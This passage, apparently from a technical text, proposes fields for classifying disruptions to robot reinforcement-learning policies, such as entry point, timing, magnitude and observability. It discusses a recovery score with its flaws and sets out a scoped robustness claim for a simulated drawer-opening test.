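A field belongs in the taxonomy if two disruptions can match in every other field and still do very different amounts of harm. The taxonomy has to include the quantity that changed as well as the entry point, because new weather and new roads share an entry point in the driving simulator, yet SVEA coped with mild changes in the weather and failed on new roads. It also has to include how the change arises, because Zhang and colleagues' Ant policy barely suffered from random sensor errors but failed completely when an adversary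 chose errors of the same size.

A taxonomy would also need to cover how a disruption changes over time. Chen and colleagues vary the motors' strength in three of their Hopper tests. One test sets it to 80% from the start, another lowers it gradually to 80% over 1,000 steps, and the third cycles it between 80% and 120% every 500 steps. A policy with memory could estimate a constant weakness once and keep using that estimate, but in the cyclical test the estimate would soon be out of date.

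Magnitude is probably the hardest field to standardise. RobustRLlib sets its four severity levels separately for each task. At the harshest level, Hopper's motors have 60% or 140% of their normal strength. In one of the mazes, the mildest level is 40% and the harshest is 5%. A policy that fails at level one in the maze may therefore have faced a larger change in motor strength than one that fails at level four on Hopper.

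Some changes have no obvious unit. In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, Wang and Liu (2025) rearrange the kitchen in a cooking game before the episode starts. They measure the size of the change as the smallest number of elementary steps that would produce it, such as putting an onion on an empty counter. This lets them compare one altered kitchen with another, but the number of steps can't be converted into units for other kinds of disruption, such as degrees of sensor error.

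A more promising common scale would express each disruption as a multiple of its size on real hardware. For the two-armed robot that inserts a battery into a mouse, Chen and colleagues found from hardware logs that commands took effect 83 milliseconds late and had errors of 0.020 radians. Both values match the second of the four levels in their simulated tests. A tester could then report a delay of 166 milliseconds and an error of 0.040 radians as twice the measured value. These two disruptions wouldn't necessarily do equal harm, but a robot's owner would know how far each is from normal operation. The method needs measurements from a real robot, so it can't be used for the simulated HalfCheetah.

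When several disruptions act together, their order can matter. Suppose a robot gives the largest possible command, 1.0, to a motor that has 80% of its strength, and a constant error adds 0.1. If the error comes after the loss of strength, the result is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. If it comes before, the result is 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, or 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.8 if the software cuts the command back to 1.0 before it reaches the motor. For this reason, RobustRLlib stores a combination of disruptions as an ordered list. It makes separate random draws for each disruption.

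### A change that observations cannot reveal

The record should also cover what the policy can find out about the disruption. Wibowo and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that starts on either the left or the right, and a camera that reports its side. Originally, the agent starts on the left with probability 0.7 and the camera is accurate. Then the probability drops to 0.3 and, at the same time, the camera begins to produce a mirror image.

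| Actual side and reported side | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Left, reported as left | 0.7 | 0 |
| Left, reported as right | 0 | 0.3 |
| Right, reported as left | 0 | 0.7 |
| Right, reported as right | 0.3 | 0 |

The camera's reading is "left" 70% of the time both before and after the change. A monitor that only counts readings would therefore raise no alarm, even though every reading is now wrong. If the agent has to walk to the middle, it will set off in the wrong direction every time.

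The agent can discover the mirroring by moving. When it steps left, the picture shows it going right. To notice this, it has to remember its command and compare successive pictures, so a policy that uses only the current picture would miss it.

A test's description should include what the policy observes, whether it has a memory, whether it keeps learning, and whether its training included the disruption, because two policies might face the same mirrored camera and only one might be able to correct for it. Wibowo and colleagues leave the reverse problem, inferring from the data which component has changed, to future research.

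### Scoring recovery

A taxonomy needs to record how success is measured, because the same policies can rank differently on average return, worst-case return and safety. For policies that continue to learn, it also needs to include a measure of recovery. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* recommends analysing performance as a time series while the agent acts, since single summary numbers can hide how much a result depends on the experimental set-up.

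Wibowo and colleagues combine several such measurements into the *shift adaptation score*, or SAS, which produced the scores from 0 to 1 in their grid experiments:

SAS = √(Z_final × Z_end) / [ 1 + (T / H)(1 − G)(1 − Z_end) ]

All the performance values run from 0 to 1. Z_end is performance at the end of the test window, which has length H. Z_final is average performance after the change, shifted partway towards the average before the change. T is the time the agent takes to reach a chosen recovery target, and G is the improvement in performance from its lowest point to the end. The denominator penalises slow recovery, especially when the agent still performs badly at the end.

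For DQN with moving obstacles, the averages were Z_final = 0.844, Z_end = 0.912 and G = 0.252, and recovery took 91 of the 150 episodes. The numerator is then about 0.88 and the denominator about 1.04, which gives a score of about 0.84.

The formula can give strange results. Suppose the recovery target is 0.90, as in the grid experiments, and an agent performs at 0.80 both before and after the change. It never falls below its earlier average, so it doesn't need to recover, T is zero, and it scores 0.80. If it dips to 0.79 for a single episode, it does need to recover. Because it never reaches 0.90, the formula sets T to the whole window, and its score drops to 0.67. Another agent that falls from 1.00 to 0.80 and stays there scores 0.68, slightly more than the agent that dipped by 0.01 for one episode.

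A single score is therefore a poor substitute for its components, and Wibowo and colleagues recommend reporting both. They separately report the immediate change in performance, before the agent has learned anything from the new conditions. Their procedure includes a control run with no disruption, so that ordinary learning isn't mistaken for recovery.

### Six cases

A taxonomy with these fields should be able to describe most disruptions that a robot meets. The table tries it on six.

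| Case | What it perturbs | Component it alters | Possible unit of size | What the policy could use to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worn motor | Action | Dynamics | Share of commanded torque | Its commands and the resulting movements |
| Moved camera | Observation | Observation mechanism | Centimetres and degrees | Its movements and successive pictures |
| Delayed commands | Timing | Dynamics, if the state includes waiting commands | Milliseconds | A record of past commands |
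| Compressed network | The policy's own calculation | Policy implementation | Share of decisions that change | Possibly nothing in the sensor readings |
| Changed goal | Task | Starting state or reward | Distance moved | The goal, if the policy can observe it |
| Another agent's new behaviour | Surroundings | Dynamics, from one agent's viewpoint | No obvious unit | The other agent's recent actions |

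A standard taxonomy can easily classify the worn motor and the moved camera if it records both the cause and the altered component. To cover the compressed network, it should also have a separate entry point for the policy's own computation, which the earlier list of six lacks, because rounding affects a policy differently from motor noise. Suppose a network scores one command 0.54 and another 0.46, and picks the higher. If a smaller processor rounds both to 0.5, the choice becomes a tie. Rounding matters only when two scores are close, whereas motor noise affects commands even when the network's choice is clear. Rounding was fairly harmless in the grid experiments, where A2C and PPO both had a higher adaptation score after it than after any other change.

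Moving the goal changes the starting state if the goal's position is part of the state, but it changes the reward mechanism if the position is a fixed number inside the reward function. The classification therefore depends on how the programmer wrote the task, even though the robot's problem may be the same in both versions. Whether the robot can see the goal matters more, because a trained policy that can't see it won't respond to the move.

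How we classify the last case depends on which agents we treat as part of the environment, so the record needs to state this. For a single robot in a warehouse, a forklift driver is part of the environment, so a new driving style changes the dynamics. Gu and colleagues likewise treat a second robot arm that gets in the way as an external disturbance. But Wibowo and colleagues note that the classification changes if we describe all the agents jointly. The driver then has a policy too. If the driver learned the new style, there would seem to be no shift to classify, because Wibowo and colleagues don't count learning as a shift.

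The taxonomy should also distinguish disruptions that respond to the policy from those that don't, and treat adversarial responses as a special case of the first kind. Disruptions are usually classed as random or adversarial, but a driver who brakes whenever the robot comes near is neither, because the driver is reacting to the robot without trying to make it fail.

### A robustness claim with its scope

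The drawer-opening test in RobustRLlib is detailed enough to serve as a complete example. Shortening the claim to "SPiDR-PPO is robust to changed dynamics" would also suggest protection against many conditions that nobody tested.

The policy stayed within its joint-limit budget in an average of 84% of episodes across 14 conditions, which could mean 84% in every condition, or 98% in twelve of them and zero in the other two. A buyer who expects a particular fault would need the result for that fault. The disruption sizes are also relative to the training ranges, so relating them to normal wear would require a measurement on a real arm.

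| Field | Claim, based on tests by Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Policy and task | SPiDR-PPO, trained with domain randomisation and a joint-limit budget, opens a drawer with a simulated Franka arm |
| Entry points | Action, dynamics and timing |
| Quantities and sizes, with training ranges in brackets | Robot friction 0.4 or 1.8 (0.8–1.25); handle friction 0.5 or 2.0 (1.0–1.5); cabinet mass ×0.6 or ×1.4 (×0.8–1.2); either of two arm-control settings ×0.75 or ×1.25 (×0.9–1.1); drawer damping ×0.25 or ×2 (×0.5–1.5); commands 50 or 67 milliseconds late (0–33) |
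| How the changes arise | The testers set one quantity to a fixed value, and the others vary at random within their training ranges |
| Timing | The conditions differ between training and use |
| Combination | Only one quantity is outside its training range at a time |
| Learning | The policy receives no further training |
| Measure of success | The drawer opens more than 30 centimetres in 99.6% of episodes, and the joint-limit cost stays within 20 in 84% |
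| Amount of evidence | Fourteen conditions, with results averaged across training runs |
| Outside the claim | Sensor errors, a drawer in a new place, faults that develop during an episode, two quantities outside their ranges at once, and physical arms |
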